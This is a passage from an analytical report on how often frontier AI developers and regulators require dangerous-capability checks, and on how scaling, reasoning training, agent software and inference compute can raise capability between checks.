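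A public model released just after one Risk Report's cut-off date, and not judged significantly more capable, could wait about seven months to appear in the next one. The cut-off date may be up to 30 days before a report's publication, and the next report may come six months after that publication. Anthropic would normally publish a system card for the model in the meantime. It introduced the cut-off date because it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months. The same preference for depth over frequency led it to drop the three-month interval in 2024.

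Google's current framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, ties checks to stages of development. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers. After each post-training run, it compares snapshots of the model with the last one it fully assessed. The comparison uses general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and Google may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

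A later version of the model needs a new full assessment before release only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance, and Google also believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A model could therefore improve a great deal without triggering a full assessment if Google remained confident that it was far from any threshold.

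As under Anthropic's 2024 rule, small gains cannot add up unnoticed, and testing after post-training gives evaluators a usable model. Google intends to manage risk throughout development, but its approach is weakest during pre-training because the events that trigger a comparison or an assessment come later. On a timetable like Beam's, the first comparison would come only after about eight weeks of training.

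OpenAI replaced its 2x rule in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* is organized around deployments. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art even if OpenAI uses them only internally, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. It also covers model updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

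| Developer and date | Growth that triggers a check | Time limit | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute | 3 months | None |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x effective compute | None | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x effective compute (an aim) | 3 months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute | 6 months of accumulated improvements | Decision of the Responsible Scaling Officer |
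| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed multiple | None | Planned release, major internal agent, or major change in access or capability |
| Google, April 2026 | No fixed multiple | None | First external release; end of a post-training run (comparison only) |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed multiple | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; significantly riskier model in internal use |

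### What the law requires

Williams and Freund describe the companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation in the European Union, California and New York. Lawmakers adopted the idea of a written framework but did not set a multiple by which compute can grow before a developer must test.

The EU's rules are the most specific about checks during development. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points themselves, based on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, and must justify the choice in their framework. An earlier draft gave the example of a check at every two- to four-fold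 rise in effective compute, but the final text leaves it out.

Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. For their most capable models, they must then update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and to review their safety framework at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

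SB 53 does not specify how much a model may improve before the developer must assess it again, so a quarterly summary can be only as current as the latest assessment, which may not be from that quarter.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires a yearly review of the developer's framework. The main difference in timing from California's law is that developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The authorities get information sooner, but only after an incident has occurred.

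A developer can meet all of these requirements with a long check interval if it can defend that interval to the EU. The developer therefore still chooses the length of the interval.

### The case for and against a fixed number

The best argument for dropping numerical intervals is that effective compute leaves out most post-training. A rule based on it can require a full assessment of a weak snapshot early in pre-training and none during weeks of reinforcement learning. The end of a post-training run is a more natural time to test, because the model is then close to the form people will use.

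Anthropic also found that fixed deadlines take staff away from work that would improve the checks. A single careful analysis can sometimes cover several similar models. The industry recommendations in Anthropic's current policy allow for this, so a developer need not repeat the same work for every release.

A numerical interval, however, makes it easier to establish whether a check is late. Because Anthropic had set itself a deadline, it could report that it was three days late in 2024. If an analysis is due when a model becomes "significantly more capable", nobody outside the company can tell whether it is late, and the people who make that judgment work for a company that benefits from moving quickly. With a numerical interval, training teams also know in advance when they will have to set aside time and chips for testing.

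The new schedules also leave a gap in pre-training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a developer that waits until the end of post-training to test a model could find that it had crossed a threshold weeks earlier.

In *responsible scaling policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" but points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise its policy. Its three-month limit lasted 13 months, and its 4x rule lasted 29. But Anthropic had to publish each change to the 2023 policy, so outsiders could see exactly how much the rule had loosened. In 2024 it also explained why it was allowing more time. Under the current policy, Anthropic could become slower to judge a model "significantly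 more capable" without changing the policy's wording.

A developer could combine the two approaches by checking after every post-training run, as Google does, and also capping how much effective compute can grow during pre-training without a check. The cap would matter most in a large new run, where the first post-training check might otherwise come several doublings of effective compute too late. A short run that ends only slightly ahead of the last checked model would rarely reach the cap.

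## How much capability extra training compute can add between checks

A cap on compute growth limits how much a dangerous skill can improve between two checks only if a given rise in compute brings a limited gain in that skill. Loss meets this condition because it follows a smooth scaling curve, but success on a particular task rises less smoothly. The same 4x rise in compute may add almost nothing, or turn a model that occasionally succeeds into one that usually does.

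### Why loss falls smoothly while task success can climb steeply

Loss is an average over all the text a model has to predict, so a sudden gain in one skill barely moves it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that loss varies from one document to another. As an invented example, if a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0, average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice. Many skills could therefore appear abruptly at different points in training while the overall curve still looked smooth.

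A second effect is that on tasks with several steps, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the completion rate. If a task needs ten steps and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing the task is that probability to the tenth power. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of tasks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60%. Gains from a lower starting point have less effect, since going from 50% to 70% per step raises the completion rate only from 0.1% to 3%.

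To relate success to compute, researchers often use the S-shaped (logistic) curve introduced earlier, on which each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor:

**new odds = old odds × e^(k × d)**

Here *d* is the number of compute doublings and *k* is the slope, or how steeply the skill rises. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. If compute quadruples and the slope is 0.5, the odds grow 2.7-fold and success reaches 23%. With a slope of 1 it reaches 45%, and with a slope of 2 it reaches 86%.

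Real models have shown slopes in this range. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models. On an arithmetic benchmark, the model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, the one with 13 billion scored 8% and the one with 175 billion scored 80%. OpenAI trained them all on the same amount of data, so compute grew in proportion to size. That implies a slope of about 1.9 per doubling of compute between the first two models and 1.0 between the last two. These slopes are not typical, because arithmetic became a famous example for how sharply its scores rose, but they show that a slope of 2 is possible.

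### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They plotted published scores from several model families against training compute and found dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it.

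On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture was at fault, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar architecture and about eight times the compute.

These results are too coarse to show how much capability a model can gain between checks. The two largest PaLM models differ by a factor of 8.6 in training compute, and the two largest GPT-3 models by 13.5. The scores would look the same whether the ability appeared within one doubling of compute or improved steadily over three.

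In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. If a model has to get every token of an answer right, and its errors are independent, then:

**accuracy ≈ e^(−n × loss)**

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and the loss is the model's average loss on those tokens. Loss can fall smoothly while accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then shoots up.

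They tested this in several ways:

- They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Scored on exact answers, the models seemed to improve suddenly. Scored on how many digits would need correcting, the same outputs improved smoothly.
- They gave the models many more questions. Small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic turned out to succeed at a low rate, which rose steadily with size.
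- They reviewed claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no credit for a near miss.
- They produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing an all-or-nothing metric.

This is strong evidence that scoring exaggerates jumps, but a smooth curve can still be steep. If the loss on an answer's tokens fell as slowly as in the invented curve used earlier (an exponent of −0.1 and no floor), quadrupling compute would raise accuracy from 10% to only about 13%, regardless of the answer's length. By the same formula, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% implies that loss on the answers fell 11-fold while compute rose 13.5-fold, so the skill itself was improving far faster than general prediction.

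Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but noted that this did not let anyone predict when the scores would start to rise. They also noted that several of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps where progress could go unmeasured.

Later experiments linked the start of the rise to a level of loss. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on twelve tasks, with snapshots of the larger models about every 43 billion tokens. On eight tasks, performance improved from the beginning. The other four were school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, in English and Chinese. On these, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The two exam benchmarks showed the same pattern when the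 researchers used a continuous metric, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer.

The finding is partly reassuring for developers because performance climbed gradually past the threshold. On these tasks, the danger would be that improvement starts unexpectedly, rather than that the model masters them at once. However, the loss threshold of 2.2 does not transfer to other models, because loss depends on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens.

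Whether a model acquires a skill can also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into those that could add longer numbers than they had trained on and those that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but training only one model at each size could show a sudden jump in ability.

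The researchers found a similar split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its top layers with random weights and retrained it 80 times on a mix that included some multiple-choice questions. Some copies learned the format and others scored near zero, and the split remained when performance was measured with a continuous metric. All the copies of a model three times the size learned the format. Nobody has repeated this with frontier models, which cost too much to train many times. If they behave the same way, a smooth trend across a developer's earlier models is weak evidence about the next one, because it might fall in the successful group even if its predecessor did not.

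Irregular trends are common even among tasks that weren't chosen for being irregular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a predictable trend in loss on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance was noisy or flat, fell with scale, changed direction or improved suddenly. Trends also depended on details of the set-up. Scores on one commonsense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. Some of the irregularity may come from studying small models over a narrow range, since one task that looked flat in one study showed a trend when the models covered a wider range of loss. Still, a developer cannot assume that scores on a dangerous-capability test will follow a smooth curve before plotting them.

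### Why partial credit does not remove the danger

Scoring with partial credit makes progress easier to see, but some dangers arise only when a whole task succeeds. A synthesis that fails at one essential step, for example, produces no pathogen. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) object to Schaeffer's argument because the outcome of interest may itself be discontinuous in many settings that matter for policy. In the ten-step example, a rise in per-step success from 80% to 95% looks modest to the developer measuring it, but it raises an attacker's completion rate from 11% to 60%.

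It makes sense to measure both success per step and success on the whole task. Success per step gives the earlier warning, while the capability threshold should refer to the whole task, because completing it causes the harm. The developer should also record each step separately. If a model is perfect at nine steps and succeeds at the tenth only 5% of the time, its average per step is about 90%, but it completes only 5% of tasks. Improving at the tenth step alone could then make it reliable.

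Even a low completion rate may be dangerous. If an attacker can try ten times and can tell when an attempt has worked, an 11% success rate gives about a 69% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. For cyberattacks that are easy to retry, the threshold may have to be set at a success rate that would be considered poor on a benchmark.

### Forecasting a skill that has not appeared yet

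Extending a trend is impossible while every model scores at chance. Snell and colleagues found a way to get some information earlier. When they fine-tuned weak models on a task, the models began to succeed at a higher loss, and so with less pre-training, than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved the starting point further. The method works as follows:

1. Take snapshots of a model that still performs at chance.
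2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of data for the task.
3. Find the loss at which performance starts to rise for each amount of data.
4. Fit a curve to those points and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted the curve to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. They held back the later snapshots to measure how far ahead the method worked.

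| Task | How far ahead in compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3x | 2.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9x | 2.0 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3x | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9x | 0.9 |

Only one of the four forecasts reached 4x ahead in compute, and none came near 6x. The tolerance was also generous for forecasts over this range. On the invented loss curve used earlier, going from a loss of 2.5 to 2.4 takes 2.9 times the compute, so a forecast could be off by most of a 4x interval and still count as correct. Many of the actual errors were much smaller.

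The method predicts when a skill will start to appear but not how steeply it will rise afterwards. In a harder trial, Snell and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which could solve almost none of the problems in a difficult coding benchmark. They predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody could test the prediction. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may be less informative about agents, which must combine many skills.

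Performance on a task is easier to forecast once models have begun to succeed at it. OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's coding performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used results from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Its method assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. The paper found that several skills thought to emerge suddenly followed S-shaped curves predictable from smaller models, and that GPT-4's performance as an agent was predictable from simpler benchmarks.

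### How forecasts have done since 2025

Forecasts for open models now have small average errors. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict how a model's accuracy will change. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. But the forecast for a single task can be far off even when the average error is small, and a check schedule has to allow for that.

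*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* comes closer to the worst case by estimating the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below at a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring below this estimate was within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising over time even at fixed compute. The researchers tested newer models only within the range of compute that the older ones had covered, so the result doesn't show whether the estimates would hold for a larger model.

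Forecasting errors are larger at the frontier. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 models, fitting a curve to older models and using it to predict the performance of the best newer ones. The typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The two most accurate methods used a model's release date rather than its training compute. The researchers also had to use release dates to forecast agent performance because they lacked published compute figures.

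Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would score 87% by January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) lists the leading model at that time, Claude Opus 4.5, at 80.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April, about three months later than forecast.

Other forecasts were also too high on this benchmark. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's own scenario for AI development and a survey of forecasters both predicted faster progress in coding than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasts were too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

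| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 too high |
| Forecasting survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 6 too high |
| Median forecast reviewed by Epoch AI: Cybench, 2025 | Not given | Not given | 20 too low |

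Respondents made their largest error on the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability, where they underestimated the scores. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects that they relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend, and that they expected developers to hesitate to report high scores. Better forecasting habits might therefore have reduced the error.

Forecasts based on past trends can also be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR researcher's forecasts of AI software skills, which already looked much too conservative a month after she made them. The longest time horizon had been about five hours, and the past trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

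Compute, algorithms and post-training all changed over the periods these frontier forecasts cover, so the forecasts do not isolate the effect of a 4x rise in compute. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *Declare and Justify* that developers could not justify assuming that warning signs will appear far enough ahead of a dangerous capability, partly because forecasters had no track record. Forecasters now have a short track record, but it consists mostly of predicting benchmark scores from dates.

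METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, would require a developer to estimate how much more compute it could use without crossing a threshold. An outside organization would have to approve the developer's case before training continued. This would at least commit the developer to a prediction that the next check could test.

### What a 2x, 4x or 6x rise could bring

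The table applies the logistic formula to two hypothetical starting points. The slopes are assumptions, although GPT-3's arithmetic scores imply slopes of about 1 to 2.

| Rise in effective compute | Starting success rate | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| 4x | 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 6x | 1% | 4% | 12% | 64% |
| 2x | 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 4x | 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
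| 6x | 10% | 29% | 60% | 95% |

If the training method stays the same, a 4x rise in compute is unlikely to move loss far from its predicted value. It is also unlikely to greatly improve every skill at once, since the general capability index described earlier implies that 4x would lift a typical benchmark score from 50% to about 56%.

The evidence does not rule out a model's success rate on a single skill rising from 10% to 86% when training compute grows 4x between checks. With 6x growth, a model could go from almost always failing to succeeding most of the time. Checking at every doubling is safer, because even with a slope of 2, a model that starts at 10% would still be below 50% at the next check. But no study has established a maximum slope, and with a slope of 4, a single doubling would take the model from 10% to 86%.

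A developer can estimate the slope from its own snapshots, but small tests give poor estimates. In an invented example, a model scores 3% on 200 questions and 8% after one doubling of training compute. The slope is then about 1, which predicts a score of 41% after a further 4x increase in compute. Chance variation alone allows a slope anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 (at 95% confidence), so the predicted score could be anywhere from 9% to 82%. Using more questions or scoring individual steps would narrow this range.

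A developer can't estimate a slope from a score of zero, so it needs an easier version of the task, partial credit or fine-tuned snapshots to find out whether the model is close to acquiring the skill. Low scores matter more for setting the safety buffer when slopes are steep, because with a slope of 2, a model two doublings away from a 50% success rate scores only about 2%. All these figures exclude gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

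## Capability added by fine-tuning, tools and inference compute

A model can also improve a great deal between checks while its training compute barely grows. Training compute can even fall from one model to the next. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 would therefore have placed behind GPT-4.5 on a schedule based on raw training compute.

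Some of these improvements change the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, such as demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions. In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model attempts problems whose answers can be checked, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

Other improvements don't change the weights. A better prompt might include solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Tools let the model search the web or run code. Agent software, often called a scaffold, lets it plan, act, see the results and keep notes. More inference compute (the computation a model uses while it works on a task) lets it think for longer or try again. Many copies of a model can divide a task, or attempt it separately and submit the best result.

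### How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare the benefit of a new prompt with the benefit of a calculator, or either with the benefit of more training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put them all on one scale. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match its benefit. The calculation has four steps:

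1. Measure the performance of a model that used training compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach the second result.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

In one experiment, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the model picked the one most likely to be correct. This combination outscored a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters that used about 26 times the training compute but didn't use this method. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 26 times. The exact figure is unknown because finding it would require a larger model that only just matched the combination's score. Training the copy that judged the solutions took about 0.05% of the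 original training compute, but each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

### The first systematic estimates

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for a range of techniques and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques produced gains equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5x, and some by more than 20x. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute.

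| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9x on several tests | None | Up to 10x |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26x on mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
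| Agent software that explores several courses of action (LATS) | Over 10x on coding | None | About 80x |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5x on science, over 67x on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

These gains are often narrow. Toolformer did not improve noticeably at translation, even though it had a translation tool. Some of the estimates are also sensitive to the choice of models. The 9x estimate for step-by-step reasoning came from a model family whose largest model had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another family, they got between 1.2x and 2x on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave no meaningful estimate because the larger model did worse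 than the smaller one.

A huge gain may only mean that extra training compute does little to improve results on that test. One calculation in the survey gave a gain of 1,200,000x, which its researchers did not believe. The measure does not work for tasks that no model can do without tools. Researchers also tend to publish comparisons that make their technique look good. The survey is good evidence that cheap techniques can be worth several doublings of training compute, but a developer should not treat its 5x figure as a constant when scheduling safety checks.

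### Reasoning training

The following year OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the models now called reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits an S-shaped curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, then uses it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much as GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with 10x as the central figure. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

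Outsiders don't know for certain which models the developers started from, and the method cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements made at the same time. But the benefit was broad, as reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on only about 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection.

Part of the gain comes from the training and part from the longer thinking it makes possible. Epoch AI estimated the two parts separately using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended thinking, and found them roughly equal. The two factors multiply, so if the total gain is 10x, each part contributes about 3.2x.

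Gains from reinforcement learning vary over the course of a run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the results with another S-shaped curve, on which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that short runs mostly teach a model to present its answers properly and bring out ability it already had. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the researchers regard as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. A test early in a reinforcement learning run may therefore be a poor guide to the model's capability at the end.

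The cost has also grown since 2023. Beam's reinforcement learning, described earlier, took about 1.7 times as much chip time as its pre-training.

### Agent software

In an early test of agents, METR (2024) gave several versions of GPT-4 the same simple software and a set of moderately easy tasks. The raw pre-trained model solved 5% of them, and the version with OpenAI's post-training solved 30%. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best software. METR then put considerable effort into better tools, prompts and ways of choosing actions, but the score rose only to 38%, which could have been due to chance.

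Newer models can be much more sensitive to the software around them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Each model worked with three kinds of agent software: a simple loop of thinking and acting, a version that wrote a full plan first, and a team in which the model played planner, worker and reviewer. On the harder tasks, the choice of software changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, or by 14 points counting those runs as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points.

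Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their software, but the results contradicted this. The simple loop also had different tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software's structure. This limitation matters less for scheduling checks, because someone upgrading an agent can change both the tools and the structure.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports large and reliable gains when a strong model writes the software for a weaker one. The gains shrank as the weaker model improved, because it made fewer mistakes that the software could correct. Together with Starace's results, this suggests that a model's remaining mistakes are a better guide to its possible gain than its general strength is.

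### More compute at the time of use

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how far performance rises when a model can use more inference compute. They raised the token limit for each attempt, let models submit more than one answer, and replaced old parts of long attempts with summaries.

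| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Increase in limit | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10x | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78x | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4x | 1.3 |
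| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9x | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625x | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is weak evidence about the value of inference compute, because the limit rose by only 1.4x and all six models were still improving when they reached it. HealthBench is a clearer case where extra compute did not help. Results differed greatly between models in the first two averages, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

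In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon on cyberattack tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. On the trend described earlier (2.4x for every 4x in effective compute), this sevenfold rise would be equivalent to about 20x more training compute, with a range of 14x to nearly 100x depending on the family of models used to fit the trend. This conversion is rough because the trend doesn't come from cyberattack tasks.

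Anyone with enough money can obtain this kind of gain. In a separate study of attacks on simulated networks, AISI found that increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off, and required no technical skill from the operator. More people will be able to afford such budgets as token prices fall.

Inference compute can be used for many attempts as well as long ones. In a coding experiment that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a small model that generated a million candidate solutions per problem outperformed a larger one that generated a thousand, even though the larger one had about 100 times the training compute. Extra attempts help most when there is a way to tell which one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised scores by 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer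 was correct, but by only 9 points when they did not. An attacker trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, while someone growing a pathogen may wait days. Large amounts of inference compute may therefore add more to cyberattack skills than to biological ones.

Most systems in which copies of a model cooperate still rely on elaborate prompts. Epoch AI expects developers to train models to work together instead, which would be another source of capability gains that testing a single model would miss.

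### Adding these gains to a rise in training compute

If a technique is worth the same factor at every size of model, its gain multiplies with the growth in training compute:

**jump = growth in training compute × compute-equivalent gain**

Gains from training compute and from added techniques multiply, so they add when measured in doublings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains its next model with 4x the compute of the last checked model and adds a technique worth 5x. The total jump is 4 × 5 = 20x, or 2 + 2.32 = 4.32 doublings. A 6x safety buffer covers only 2.58 doublings, so it would be 1.74 doublings too small even if the test were perfect.

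The effect on a dangerous skill can be large. On the logistic curve from the previous section, with an assumed slope of 0.5 and an invented starting success rate of 10%, a 4x rise raises that rate to 23% and a 20x rise raises it to 49%. With a slope of 1, the rates are 45% and 89%.

The next table keeps the invented 4x rise in training compute and varies the other factor.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Total jump | Doublings |
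|---|---|---|
| 1x (low end of Epoch AI's range for reasoning) | 4x | 2.0 |
| 5x (exceeded by most techniques in the 2023 survey) | 20x | 4.3 |
| 10x (Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning) | 40x | 5.3 |
| 100x (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 400x | 8.6 |

A technique counts in full toward the gain between checks only if the earlier model was checked without it. If the earlier model was checked with techniques worth 3x and the new one has techniques worth 15x, the gain since that check is 5x, and a developer that counts the full 15x would overstate it.

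### When gains multiply and when they overlap

The calculation should use the technique's value on the new, larger model. In the example above, if a technique worth 5x on the old model is worth 8x on the new one, the jump is 32x. If it is worth only 2x on the new model, the jump is 8x.

A technique can become more or less valuable as models get larger or train for longer. According to Davidson and colleagues, larger models often benefit more from new techniques, and the smaller versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learn more efficiently from reinforcement learning. But a technique loses value if extra training removes the errors it corrects, as with the software in *AI4AI at Test-Time*.

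Techniques can also overlap, so that two which fix the same errors produce a smaller combined gain than the product of their separate gains. Davidson and colleagues suspected that this is common but found too few studies to test it. Gundlach and colleagues, as described earlier, found such overlap among changes to pre-training.

Multiplying gains together can count the same benefit twice. Epoch AI's 10x figure for reasoning models, for example, already includes the benefit of longer thinking, so it partly overlaps with a separate gain from a larger token limit.

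Other techniques are effective only in combination. In METR's experiment, the raw GPT-4 model had tools for running code but could do little with them before post-training. METR had spent only a day or two adapting the raw model's prompt, so the effect of post-training may be exaggerated, but the result shows how a tool's value can depend on what the model has learned to do with it. For combinations like this, multiplying the separate gains underestimates the combined gain.

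The safest approach is to test the new model with all the techniques together and compare it with the last checked model in the state it was in when checked. If that is not yet possible, multiplying the separate gains is cautious for techniques that overlap, but it can underestimate the combined gain from techniques that depend on each other.

### Gains after a model has passed its check

A model that passes a safety check can become more dangerous with no further work by its developer. Researchers publish better prompts and agent software, and customers may fine-tune the model through the developer's service. *AI4AI at Test-Time* recommends using the strongest model available to write the agent software, so each new release may also make older models more capable.

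A developer that still controls a model can retest it, block risky uses or withdraw it. It loses those options if the weights are stolen. The thief can apply any new technique to the weights, so the relevant capability gain builds up for as long as the stolen model remains useful, and shortening the interval between checks does not limit that gain.

Improving a stolen model may cost little. Davidson and colleagues used an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Fine-tuning at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and some of the techniques they reviewed cost less than 0.01%, or $5,000. Copying a developer's reasoning training would cost more, and the thief would need to know how to do it.

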